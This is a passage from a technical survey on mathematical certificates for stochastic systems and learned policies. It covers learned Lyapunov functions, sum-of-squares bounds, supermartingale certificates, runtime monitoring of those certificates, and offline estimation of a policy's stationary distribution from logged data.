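| Regulated random walk | 1 | 0.972 | −0.0662 | 0.932 |

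The first system is stochastic gradient descent for a logistic regression with two weights and 100 data points, using random batches of ten. With both weights starting at zero, the bound after n steps is 8.1(1 − 0.00107)ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 after about 6,300 steps. However, a single line of algebra shows that a penalty on large weights already makes every step contract by a factor of 0.999. The network improved this factor only to 1 − 0.00107, or 0.99893.

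The tandem queue has two stations in a row, each with a buffer of capacity 1, and fluid arrives in random amounts at random times. Trajectories from two nearby starting states stay the same distance apart until the whole system empties between arrivals, and then they merge. Df is therefore always 1 or 0, and convergence comes mostly from the drift towards empty buffers. The learned V is nearly a plane that rises with the total amount of fluid. From an empty start, the bound is 5.67(1 − 0.017)ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 after about 370 arrivals.

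The regulated random walk moves by a uniform amount between −⅓ and ⅓ and stops at walls at −½ and ½. Near the middle it has neither drift nor contraction, since its steps are symmetric and no single step reaches a wall. The learned V is highest there because runs that start in the middle take longest to reach a wall and merge. Qu and colleagues had earlier built a similar wedge-shaped V by hand for gradient descent near a flat minimum. When the loss near the minimum is proportional to the fourth power of the distance from it, 1 − r in their bound scales with the cube of the step size, so halving the step size makes the guaranteed convergence eight times slower.

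They did not test the method on a system with several modes. They say a suitable V can exist in theory for samplers of multimodal distributions but is hard to construct by hand.

### Checking the learned solution everywhere

The bound holds only if the inequality is true at every state, but a trained network solves the equation only approximately. For the tandem queue, the average of KV − V was −0.0989, close to the target of −0.1, but the worst estimate was −0.0668. Computing r from the average would have given 0.974, which the inequality does not support. A finer search might find a state with a value above −0.0668.

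Qu and colleagues analyse how many checks are needed when the state space is bounded and V, U and the random map are sufficiently smooth. A verifier picks M random states and estimates KV at each from N draws of the noise. To guarantee with a fixed probability that no state is worse than the worst tested one by more than e, N must grow like e⁻² and M like e⁻ᵈ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the dimension of the state space. At e = 0.01, e⁻ᵈ is 10,000 in two dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. At a billion states per second, checking 10²⁰ states would take more than 3,000 years.

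These figures omit constants that would make them larger. The proof divides the state space into small cubes and requires a test point in each. If the state space is a unit cube and KV − V + U changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, there are 80,000 small cubes in two dimensions and about 10²⁸ in ten. For a related problem, Qu and colleagues cite a lower bound that also grows like e⁻ᵈ, but it does not apply directly to systems given by random maps.

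The margin e also weakens the certificate. In the gradient descent example, e = 0.01 reduces the guaranteed decrease from 0.0986 to 0.0886 and changes r to 0.99904, which is worse than the factor of 0.999 known without a network. The network improves on that factor only if e is below about 0.0067.

### Bounding a single long-run average

A user may only need a limit on one long-run average, such as energy use or mean squared speed. This needs a weaker certificate. Let φ be the quantity of interest and L the generator of a continuous-time system. If some function V satisfies

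LV(x) + φ(x) ≤ B

for every x, then the average of φ under any stationary distribution is at most B, because the average of LV is zero. Reversing the inequality gives a lower bound. The argument does not require a unique stationary distribution or convergence.

For dX = −X dt + √2 dB, take V = x²/2. Then LV = −x·x + 1, so LV + x² = 1 everywhere. This proves that the average of x² is at most 1 and at least 1, so it is exactly 1. For the fourth power, V = x⁴/4 + 3x²/2 gives LV + x⁴ = 3, so the average of x⁴ is exactly 3. In both cases, V solves the continuous-time Poisson equation from the previous section.

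If V grows too fast, the average of LV may not be zero. In the same system, let p be the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. A function V with slope −Φ(x)/p(x) has LV = −1 at every x, so taking φ = 0 would give the false result that the average of zero is at most −1. The bound fails because V falls roughly like −exp(x²/2), which cancels the decay of the density. *Bounds for deterministic and stochastic dynamical systems using sum-of-squares optimization* (Fantuzzi, Goluskin and colleagues, 2015) gives the exact condition, which holds if V is a polynomial and the stationary density decays exponentially. For systems without noise, L reduces to LV = b·∇V, and the average is zero if every run stays bounded.

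### Searching for V with sums of squares

When the drift and φ are polynomials and the noise strength is constant, a computer can search for a polynomial V for which B − φ − LV is never negative. Nonnegativity is hard to check in general, but it is guaranteed if B − φ − LV is a sum of squares.

Take dX = −X³ dt + √2 dB, with φ = x² and V = x²/4. Then LV = ½(1 − x⁴), and with B = 1,

1 − x² − ½(1 − x⁴) = ½(x² − 1)².

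Using the square as V proves that the average of x² is at most 1. The true average is about 0.676, so a better V would give a smaller upper bound.

In general, the computer writes the polynomial as mᵀQm, where m is a vector of monomials (products of powers of the variables) and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising B over the coefficients of V and the entries of Q is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with well-developed solvers.

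Fantuzzi and colleagues applied this to the van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system in which almost every run approaches the same cycle. They bounded the average of x² + y² on the cycle to within 1% from both sides. The lower bound was harder because a run that starts at the origin stays there and has an average of zero, so no positive lower bound can hold for all starts. They therefore excluded a disc around the origin that no run enters from outside. The calculations needed high-precision arithmetic, since none of the standard solvers they tried converged reliably.

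The method can be very accurate even for chaotic systems. Tobasco, Goluskin and Doering (2017), in *Optimal bounds and extremal trajectories for time averages in nonlinear dynamical systems*, bounded the long-run average of z⁴ in the Lorenz-63 model, where z is one of the model's three variables. The highest average they knew of is about 592,827.338, which occurs on the model's shortest periodic orbit.

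| Degree of V | Monomials in 3 variables | Upper bound | Excess over the known orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 635,908 | 7.3% |
| 6 | 84 | 595,152 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 165 | 592,935 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 286 | 592,827.568 | 0.00004% |
| 12 | 455 | 592,827.344 | 0.000001% |

Tobasco and colleagues also prove that for noise-free systems that stay in a bounded region, the best bound over all smooth V equals the highest long-run average of any trajectory. *Optimal minimax bounds for time and ensemble averages* (2020) extends this result to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The theorem does not guarantee that the computed bounds become exact, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares.

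The highest average may also be of limited practical interest. In the Lorenz model, the shortest periodic orbit is unstable, so a typical run does not stay near it and has a lower average. The bound is correct for typical runs but can be loose, no matter how good V is. Adding noise removes this problem in principle, because it pushes runs off unstable orbits. But weak noise barely changes the bound obtained from a polynomial V of fixed degree. For the van der Pol oscillator, the lower bound fell to zero as the noise vanished. Fantuzzi and colleagues prevented this by adding a logarithmic term to V.

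The size of the problem grows quickly with the number of variables. There are 35 monomials of degree up to 4 in 3 variables, 715 in 9 variables and about 4.6 million in 100. *Finding extremal periodic orbits with polynomial optimisation* (2019) applies the method to a nine-variable model of shear flow, which has far fewer variables than a climate emulator or video model. Symmetry can reduce the number of monomials, but a learned model may have no symmetry.

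A neural network's drift is also usually not a polynomial, but a polynomial approximation can be enough if its error has a proven bound. Suppose a learned model has noise √2 and drift −x + g(x), where −x is the approximation and g(x) is its error, with |g(x)| ≤ 0.1 everywhere. With V = x²/2, LV + x² = 1 + x·g(x), which is at most 1 + 0.1|x|. If m is the stationary average of x², the average of |x| is at most √m, so m ≤ 1 + 0.1√m, which gives m ≤ 1.11. The approximation therefore still certifies a bound on m, but the bound on g has to hold at every state, and proving that in high dimension can be as hard as checking a learned V.

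## Certificates for the long-run behaviour of a learned policy

Developers of a learned policy often need a weaker guarantee than convergence to a stationary distribution, such as that a robot will always recover its balance, or that it will keep returning to its charger however long it runs. Supermartingale certificates can prove such guarantees. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. The certificate is a function W of the state that must behave like a supermartingale, or fall faster in expectation, in specified parts of the state space.

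### Reaching a region and staying there

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. Each step moves it 0.01 units closer with probability ¾ or 0.01 units further away with probability ¼, and it stops once it is within 1 unit. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average and cannot go below zero, so the robot needs at most 10/0.005 = 2,000 steps on average (the exact average is 1,800).

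This W is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function whose expected value falls by at least a fixed ε at every step taken from outside a target region. The Foster–Lyapunov drift condition is similar but requires a proportional decrease. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced ranking supermartingales in 2013 to prove that randomised programs terminate. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use them to certify the stability of control policies, including neural networks.

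They prove that a system with such a certificate, started at x₀, reaches the target region with probability 1 and takes at most W(x₀)/ε steps on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability of taking t steps or more is at most W(x₀)/(εt), which for the robot is 48% at t = 4,200. If the size of each step is also bounded, a second bound on this probability falls exponentially with t. For the robot, this second bound is useless up to 4,000 steps but is below 0.002% at 4,200.

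To conclude that the system stays in the region, Lechner and colleagues assume that no possible noise can push it out again. They also assume that the state space is bounded and that the system never leaves it. If the first assumption fails but the others hold, the certificate still proves that the system returns to the region with probability 1 every time it leaves.

### Training a certificate and checking it everywhere

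For a neural policy, W is usually a neural network too. Lechner and colleagues find it with a loop between two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner trains W on a grid of states, penalising it at each state where it does not fall by enough on average over sampled next states. The verifier then checks the condition at every grid point and returns any states where it fails as counterexamples. The learner draws more samples at those states and trains again. The loop ends when a candidate passes or time runs out, but running out of time proves nothing about the policy.

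To get a guaranteed upper bound on the expected next value of W, the verifier divides the possible noise values into small cells, uses interval arithmetic to find an upper limit on the next value of W in each cell, and combines these limits. Sampling cannot provide this guarantee because a sample average is only probably close to the true expectation.

Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, extend the check from the grid to the states in between. Suppose the constants are 1 for W, 2 for the policy and 1 for the dynamics, and every state is within τ of a grid point. Moving the state by τ changes the action by at most 2τ, and the next state by at most τ + 2τ = 3τ. The expected next value of W changes by at most 3τ and its present value by at most τ, so the expected decrease changes by at most 4τ. If W falls by more than 4τ on average at every grid point, it also falls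 on average at every state in between. For τ = 0.01, the grid points must show an average decrease of more than 0.04.

In general, the required decrease is τK, where

K = L_W (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1)

and L_W, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. A steep policy therefore needs a finer grid. Lechner and colleagues penalise large Lipschitz constants when they train the policy as well as the certificate.

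They tested the method on a two-dimensional linear system with limited control inputs and on an inverted pendulum, both with random noise. The linear system took four rounds of the loop and 559 seconds with τ = 0.002, and the pendulum took two rounds and 176 seconds with τ = 0.01. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension of the state.

### Requirements about infinitely many visits

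Besides reaching a region and staying there, a policy may need to visit a region repeatedly. For example, a robot whose battery keeps running low must keep returning to its charger. Let A be the set of states with a low battery and B the set of states at the charger. The requirement is that if the robot visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often. A pair (A, B) used in this way is called a Streett pair.

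Streett pairs can express a wide range of requirements, including any formula in linear temporal logic, which engineers often use to write specifications. This logic has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Standard algorithms turn each formula into a finite automaton that reads the run step by step, together with a list of Streett pairs. The verifier adds the automaton's state to the system's state and then needs one certificate for each pair.

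Abate, Giacobbe and Roy introduced the matching certificate, the Streett supermartingale, in 2024. It is a non-negative function W with two conditions:

- from states in A but not in B, W falls by at least ε on average;
- from states outside both sets, W does not rise on average.

W may rise by any amount on a step from a state in B. Between visits to B, each visit to A lowers W by ε on average. W cannot go below zero, so with probability one the system cannot keep visiting A forever without returning to B. The conditions only need to hold on an invariant, a set that contains every starting state and that the system never leaves.

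If A is the whole state space, the certificate proves that the system visits B infinitely often. If B is empty, it proves that the system visits A only finitely many times, and so eventually stays out of A.

### Requirements that may fail

The certificates so far apply only to requirements that hold with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) allows for a chance of failure by using two functions. The safety function gives an upper bound on the probability that the system ever leaves a chosen region. The liveness function proves that, with probability 1, the system either leaves that region or visits the target infinitely often.

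In their running example, a random walk starts between 2 and 3 and moves at each step by a uniform random amount between −2 and 1. It stops for good if it passes 100. The requirement is that it keeps returning to zero or below. The safety function must be at least zero outside the region and at most some η < 0 at the start, and inside the region it must fall by at least ε per step on average. If the safety function's possible one-step changes lie in an interval of length M, the probability of ever leaving the region is at most exp(8ηε/M²).

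Taking x − 100 as the safety function gives η = −97, ε = ½ and M = 3, so the walk passes 100 with probability at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the limit were 10 instead of 100, η would be −7, and the requirement would hold with probability at least 95.5%. Henzinger and colleagues search for both functions automatically when the system's dynamics and controller are polynomial.

A system can also meet a requirement with probability 1 and still have no Streett supermartingale. *Complete ω-regular supermartingale certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, but while the gambler is in debt, the coin is biased towards the casino. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and stays there. But the average number of rounds before the gambler first falls into debt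 is infinite, and a Streett supermartingale would imply that the average number of solvent rounds is finite.

Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues solve this by adding a set J of states from which the probability of ever returning to A is below some fixed number less than 1. In the casino, A is solvency and J is debt. If the biased coin wins 45% of the time, a gambler who is $1 in debt becomes solvent again with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82%. Each time the gambler falls into debt, there is therefore at least an 18% chance that he stays there forever, so the number of returns to solvency is finite with probability 1. The remaining step is to prove that a solvent gambler eventually falls into debt. Some existing certificates can prove such claims without requiring the average time to be finite.

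Their certificates are complete for systems with countably many states, meaning that every system that meets its requirement with probability 1 has a certificate. If the requirement may fail, some certificate proves a probability as close to the true one as desired. Splitting the problem in this way also works for continuous states, but the completeness result does not extend to them. Completeness also does not provide a practical way to find a certificate.

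### Turning a value function into a certificate

Reinforcement learning already computes a function that can serve as a certificate. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected total reward from state s, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for a discount factor γ below 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, give a reward of 1 in every state in B and in every state from which the run will never visit A or B again. Under conditions described below, they prove that

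W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

is a Streett supermartingale. It is never negative because V cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

W falls on average because V rises as the reward gets closer. In a state s without reward, V(s) is γ times the expected value of V at the next state. The expected increase in V is therefore (1 − γ) times that expected next value. If the system takes H steps on average to reach a reward, the expected next value is at least γ^(H−1), so W falls by at least

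(1 − γ)γ^(H−1).

The proof requires the system to reach a reward with probability 1 from every state in the invariant. It also requires a single H that works for every state that is in A but not in B.

This guaranteed decrease can be very small. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.0037 for H = 100 and 4 × 10⁻⁷ for H = 1,000, while W can be as large as 100. If a neural network approximates V with an error of up to e at each state, the computed decrease can be off by up to 2e, so a guarantee for H = 1,000 would need errors below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Single-precision rounding can also be too coarse, because representable numbers just below 100 are about 8 × 10⁻⁶ apart.

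The guaranteed decrease is largest when the discount is γ = 1 − 1/H. For H = 1,000, this gives γ = 0.999 and a decrease of 0.00037, although W can then be as large as 1,000. The decrease is also larger if the system never leaves the rewarded states after reaching them, because V is then 1/(1 − γ) on arrival, whereas it might otherwise be only 1. In one of Abate and colleagues' examples, the next state is half the current one plus noise between −0.1 and 0.1. Starting from 100, the system enters the range between −1 and 1 within 7 steps and stays there, and W falls by at least γ⁶, or 0.94 for γ = 0.99.

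It is generally unrealistic to identify the states from which a run never again visits A or B. Abate and colleagues therefore propose another reward that depends only on the specification, with a bonus in B and a penalty in the rest of A. They discount only steps that start in A or B. This guarantees a decrease of γ^H times the penalty, where H is now an upper limit on the expected number of visits to A before B. However, the bonus may have to be very large. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the theorem requires a bonus 176 times the penalty, which makes the upper limit on W 17,600 times the penalty.

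They tested both rewards on a 20 × 20 grid with walls, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability ⅔ and sideways otherwise. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not, and computed the value functions exactly. All the certificates for the satisfying policies passed the check at every state in the invariant, and those for the other policies failed. Using PRISM, a separate model checker, they confirmed that the other policies satisfied their specifications with probabilities between 2% and 83%.

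This confirms the theory, but PRISM can already verify a system of this size without a certificate. The method could help with large or continuous state spaces, where a network would have to approximate V, but Abate and colleagues have not yet tested that case. An approximate V would not make the method unsound, because the guarantee holds for any W that passes a rigorous check.

### One certificate, many distributions

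A Streett supermartingale does not determine how often the system visits each state. Suppose the delivery robot must return to work infinitely often, and let W be one million when it is idle and 0 when it is working, with ε = 1. This certificate is valid for the original robot, which works 75% of the time, and for a robot with the two switching probabilities exchanged, which works 25% of the time. It is also valid for the robot that switches once in a million steps and for the one that always switches, whose distribution never converges.

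If a certificate also limits how much W can rise in B, as Henzinger and colleagues' liveness function does, it gives a lower bound on the share of time spent in B. Suppose W falls by at least ε on average outside B and rises by at most M on average inside it. Under a stationary distribution with a finite average of W, the average change in W is zero, so the share of time in B must be at least ε/(ε + M). For the original robot, let W be 1 when idle and 0 when working. W falls by 0.3 on average from idle and rises by 0.1 on average from working, so the robot works at least 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the time, which is the exact share.

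### Certifying the distribution itself

A certificate can also be a function of the state's distribution instead of the state. This is simplest when there are finitely many states, because the distribution is then a list of probabilities. Suppose the share w of a fleet of delivery robots that is working becomes 0.3 + 0.6w after each minute, and this share must come within 0.01 of 75% without ever exceeding 80%. This is a distributional reach-avoid requirement. The distance |w − 0.75| shrinks by 40% every minute and w never crosses 0.75, so the fleet meets the requirement from any starting share up to 80%. A certificate for a single robot could not express this requirement, because each robot keeps switching between working and not working.

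Shen and colleagues develop such certificates for continuous states. In their dissimilarity-based Markov decision process, the policy chooses an action based on the current state distribution. The cost measures how far that distribution is from a target, using, for example, the Wasserstein distance. Because the action depends on the distribution, the state on its own no longer has a fixed transition kernel.

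The space of all distributions is infinite-dimensional, so the method represents each distribution by a finite list of parameters ω, such as a mean and a variance. The certificate is a Lyapunov function W(ω), which is zero at the target's parameters ω* and positive elsewhere. If W falls at every step by an amount that depends on the distance from ω to ω*, the parameters converge to ω*. The distribution then converges to the target, provided that a small distance between parameters always means a small dissimilarity between distributions.

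This is exact only if the distribution always stays in the chosen family, which rarely happens outside special cases such as linear systems with Gaussian noise. In the system X′ = ½X + a + Z, where Z is normal with mean 0 and variance ¾, the mean m becomes ½m + a and the variance v becomes ¼v + ¾. The target is N(2, 1). With the action a = 1 − 0.3(m − 2), the error in the mean shrinks to a fifth at each step and the error in the variance to a quarter, so W = |m − 2| + |v − 1| falls by at least 75% per step. The policy does not affect the variance, because at each step it applies the same action to every state.

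Now suppose the policy's estimate of m can be wrong by 0.3. Its action, and so the next mean, can be wrong by 0.09. After one step, W is at most 0.25 times its previous value plus 0.09, so it is certain to fall only while it is above 0.12. Shen and colleagues use the term "residual set" for the parameters at which the certificate no longer guarantees a decrease. They show that, for a policy trained with an approximate model, the size of this set depends on the errors in the model's predictions and in its value function. Errors in estimating the current distribution enlarge the set further. The certificate guarantees exact convergence only if these errors vanish at the target.

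In a scalar linear example with a known model, their certificates held wherever they checked. They then trained policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The target was a uniform distribution over a band of speeds just below a speed limit and over a narrow range of body angles. A single robot cannot observe its state distribution, so the policy received the latest observation along with means and standard deviations over a sliding window of recent readings.

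The table gives results without sensor noise, averaged over five training runs. All the methods build on the reinforcement learning algorithm SAC. The first column of results is the Wasserstein distance between the target speeds and the actual speeds from step 500 onwards. The second is the share of those steps at which the recent distribution was within a set threshold of the target.

| Method | Distance from target | Share of steps near target | Steps above speed limit per episode |
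|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.98 | 1% | 219 |
| SAC with a speed constraint | 0.73 | 23% | 7 |
| Speed constraint, critic learns the distribution of returns | 1.04 | 0% | 11 |
| The same, with distribution estimates as policy input | 0.30 | 22% | 2 |
| Speed constraint, distribution estimates and target matching | 0.13 | 99% | 1 |

The third and fourth methods differ only in the policy's input, so the distribution estimates account for the improvement between them. The comparison with the last method is less fair, because only that method's training reward included the distance from the target. Target matching was also unreliable without the speed constraint. In three of five training runs, the policy failed to stay in the target band, and the average distance was 0.81.

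Shen and colleagues did not certify any of the HalfCheetah policies. These results therefore describe behaviour in the second half of short episodes and do not prove that the distribution would remain stable in a much longer run.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

The certificates above require an expected value over the noise, so the verifier must know the noise distribution. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) assumes only that the dynamics are known and continuous, that the noise is independent at each step, and that the verifier knows a bounded set of possible noise values, every part of which has positive probability. The goal is to prove that the system stays in a bounded safe set forever with high probability.

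They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, a set that no possible noise can push the system out of. For example, suppose X′ = ½X + D, where the noise D lies between −1 and 1. The interval from −2 to 2 is a robust invariant set, because the next state is at most ½ × 2 + 1 = 2 in size. A safe set from −1.5 to 1.5 contains no such set, because four values of D in a row above 0.9 push the system out from any starting state. If D is uniform, each block of four steps has a 1 in 160,000 chance of producing such a run, so the system eventually leaves with probability 1.

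A robust invariant set depends on which noise values are possible, not on how likely they are, so the verifier can find one without samples. Wu and colleagues search for a function v that is negative outside the safe set and satisfies v(x′) ≥ γv(x) for every safe state x and every possible next state x′, with γ now any chosen constant between 0 and 1. The states where v is at least zero then form a robust invariant set. In the example, v = 4 − x² with γ = ½ works for a safe set from −3 to 3.

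The procedure needs noise samples only to show that the system is likely to reach this set within a fixed number of steps without first leaving the safe set. With confidence 1 − δ over the samples, if the procedure accepts a certificate, the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε from every state that the certificate covers.

The invariance certificate depends heavily on which noise values the verifier assumes are possible. If a gust of wind can be stronger than assumed, the set may not be invariant. If Gaussian noise is added to the next state, no bounded set is invariant, and the system eventually leaves every bounded safe set.

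### Monitoring a certificate during deployment

All these proofs concern a model, and the real system may behave differently. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore test a certificate while the system runs. A single step cannot refute the certificate, since W only has to fall on average. Their monitor instead accumulates evidence against it by betting that W will fall by less than the certificate requires.

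In the robot example, W should fall by 0.005 per step on average. The monitor scores each step by adding 0.005 to the actual change in W and dividing the result by 0.02. A step backwards scores ¾ and a step forwards scores −¼, so the average score is zero if the robot slips backwards a quarter of the time. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and sets a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step. After the step, it multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ × score.

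If the certificate is valid, the monitor's wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 then has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one, however long the system runs. If the robot slips half the time, a constant stake of ½ brings the wealth to 20 after about 32 steps. If it slips 30% of the time instead of 25%, even the best constant stake takes about 470 steps.

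Violations may also occur only in certain places. In Giacobbe and colleagues' example, a hill between distances 3 and 7 makes the robot slip more often. Their monitor therefore divides its wealth among several strategies that set each stake from past scores. Some strategies give more weight to recent scores, and others to scores from nearby states.

They tested the monitors on three control systems with altered dynamics, where they could calculate exactly when the certificate failed. Across 18 settings, the monitor that gave more weight to nearby states raised an alarm in an average of 83.8% of runs, compared with 29.7% for the monitor that weighted all past scores equally and 28.2% for the one that gave more weight to recent scores. In a building whose heating was 8% weaker, the nearby-state monitor detected the fault in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, and the other two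 never did.

Weak violations were hard to detect even when they were constant. When a linear controller lost 5% of its control input, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but each monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 20 of 50 runs. With a 20% loss, every monitor raised an alarm in every run. A run without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate holds, and no evidence about states the system has not visited.

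The policy may still succeed after an alarm. If the steepest part of the hill raises the chance of slipping from 25% to 35%, the distance still falls by at least 0.003 per step on average. The original certificate is invalid, but the robot still reaches its target with probability 1, in at most about 3,300 steps on average. If the robot always slips at the steepest point, it never gets past that point. The monitor tests the same inequality in both cases, so after an alarm someone has to work out whether a weaker certificate still holds.

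## Estimating a policy's stationary distribution from logged data and world models

A monitor works only while the policy is running, but developers often want to know where a new policy would take a system before anyone runs it. At that point, they may have only logs from other policies or a world model trained on such logs.

### Each policy has its own occupancy

The state-action occupancy d(s, a) of a policy π is the long-run share of steps on which the system is in state s and takes action a. It equals d(s)π(a | s), where d(s) is the stationary distribution under π. A new policy usually changes both factors.

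Suppose the delivery robot has two modes. In careful mode, it goes idle with probability 0.1 when working and starts work with probability 0.3 when idle, as before. In hasty mode, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The logs come from a policy that picks a mode by coin flip every minute, so on average the robot switches with probability 0.2 in either direction and works half the time. The new policy always uses careful mode, so the robot would work 75% of the time. The table shows what 1,000 logged steps contain on average.

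| State | Mode | Logged steps | Working next | Idle next | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | careful | 250 | 225 | 25 | 3 |
| Working | hasty | 250 | 175 | 75 | 0 |
| Idle | careful | 250 | 75 | 175 | 1 |
| Idle | hasty | 250 | 25 | 225 | 0 |

Keeping only the careful steps gives the wrong answer. The robot is working in half of those steps, because the coin-flip policy determined which state it was in when it chose careful mode.

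The traditional correction, importance sampling, weights each logged trajectory by a product of ratios, one for each step. Each ratio is the new policy's probability of the action taken divided by the logging policy's. In this example, the ratio is 2 for careful mode and 0 for hasty mode. After 20 steps, only about one trajectory in a million has a nonzero weight, and that weight is about a million. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show in their survey of such methods, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, that the mean squared weight grows exponentially with trajectory length when the ratios are independent and identically distributed.

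### Reweighting states instead of trajectories

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) proposed weighting single steps instead. Let w(s) be the new policy's stationary probability of state s divided by its probability in the logs, and let β(a | s) be the new policy's probability of taking action a in state s divided by the logging policy's. The correct weight for a logged step is w(s)β(a | s), the ratio of the two policies' state-action occupancies.

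To find w, they take the stationarity condition for the new policy, E[Pf − f] = 0 for every test function f, and rewrite it in terms of averages over the logs:

E_log[w(s) β(a | s) f(s′)] = E_log[w(s) f(s)],

where s′ is the next state. This is a flow balance: the weight arriving in each state must equal the weight already there. In the table, the weight arriving in the working state is 3 × 225 + 1 × 75 = 750, and the working steps carry a weight of 3 × 250 = 750. The robot therefore works 75% of the time under the new policy, although nobody has run it.

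Liu and colleagues prove that only the true ratio, up to a constant factor, satisfies the balance for every f if the new policy has a unique stationary distribution and the logs visit every state. In practice, they search for the w that minimizes the largest imbalance over a class of test functions. When the class is the unit ball of a kernel space, the largest imbalance has a closed form, as in the KDS.

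They also show that the error in the average reward equals the imbalance when f is the new policy's value function, which solves the Poisson equation. As with the earlier residuals, the balance must therefore hold more precisely when the system mixes more slowly.

In a taxi simulation with 2,000 states, their estimates of average reward were almost as accurate as those from running the new policy. With discounted rewards, longer trajectories made their method more accurate and importance sampling less accurate.

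### Removing the need to know the logging policy

Computing the ratio β requires the logging policy's action probabilities, which are often unknown when logs come from several sources. *DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement. It was the first of a family of methods called DICE, short for "distribution correction estimation".

Their derivation starts from a function x(s, a) that minimises

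½ E_log[x²] − E_new[x].

At each state and action, the minimizing x is the new policy's occupancy divided by the logged occupancy, which is the weight they want. The second average is over the new policy's unknown occupancy, so they substitute x = ν − γP_πν, where ν is another function, γ is a discount factor below 1, and P_πν is the expected value of ν at the next state and the new policy's next action. When they average x over the new policy's discounted occupancy, the terms from successive steps cancel, leaving (1 − γ) times the average of ν at the start of a run. They can then find ν from logged transitions and a sample of starting states.

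The discounted occupancy weights the state t steps after the start by (1 − γ)γᵗ. It is also the stationary distribution of a system that restarts with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, the system restarts every 100 steps on average. If the chain that switches once in a million steps starts in state A, its discounted occupancy of A is 99.99%, although the long-run share of A is 50%.

Setting γ to 1 does not solve this, because the term with the starting states disappears and x = 0 minimises what is left. DualDICE therefore cannot be used for average reward, as *GradientDICE* (2020) notes. *GenDICE* (2020) handles that case by also requiring the weights to average 1, which rules out the zero solution. *GradientDICE* changes GenDICE's objective so that training provably converges when the ratio is a linear function of fixed features.

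### What the logs have to contain

All these methods require the logs to cover every state and action that the new policy uses in the long run. Suppose the logging policy always used hasty mode when idle. The logs then contain no information about the probability p that an idle robot in careful mode starts work. Under the new policy, the robot works a fraction p/(p + 0.1) of the time, which can be anything from 0 to 91%.

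A ratio estimator can still return a definite answer. If it minimises the sum of squared imbalances for the two states, it puts 90% of the new policy's time in the working state, whatever p is. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting bounds in such cases. For example, if an engineer knows that p is between 0.2 and 0.4, the new policy spends between 67% and 80% of its time in the working state.

Coverage can also be too thin. If the logging policy uses careful mode on only 1% of idle steps, each of those steps gets 100 times the weight it would have if careful mode were always used, so a few of them can determine the estimate. Current methods still depend on coverage. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), for example, assumes that the new occupancy is zero wherever the logged occupancy is zero.

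The class of functions used for w must also contain a good approximation to the true ratio. If a robot's battery level affects where it goes but w depends only on its location, no amount of data will give the right weights. The class of test functions must be large enough too, since a wrong w can balance every function in a small class.

The third premise is that the new policy has a single stationary distribution. If the policy keeps the robot forever in whatever state it starts in, every w satisfies the flow balance.

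### How accurate the estimates are

No DICE method is reliably the most accurate. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (Biswas, Li and Zhu, 2026) compared three of them on two small simulated systems and four robot-arm tasks with 39-dimensional states. GenDICE had the lowest mean squared error of the three in five cases, including all the robot-arm tasks. In the sixth, a system with five state variables and linear dynamics, its error was 1.78, compared with 0.004 for a later variant, BestDICE. The paper's own method, which estimates the value function instead of the occupancy ratio, had a lower average error than GenDICE in all six cases, though the difference was not statistically clear in two.

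In *AVG-DICE*, Che, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn a value function, was more accurate than most existing ratio estimators, even though it did not correct for the different state distribution in the logs. Their own estimator did better on most tasks but lost this advantage when they changed the discount factor without retuning.

These comparisons provide little evidence about long-run behaviour. Biswas and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 and Che and colleagues mainly used 0.95, which correspond to average run lengths of only 10 and 20 steps.

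Some DICE methods also do not estimate the occupancy ratio. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a common simplification of the training procedure gives only the ratio of action probabilities. In the robot example, that ratio is β, and using it alone wrongly gives 50%. The paper adds a separate step to recover the missing state ratio.

### Running the new policy inside a world model

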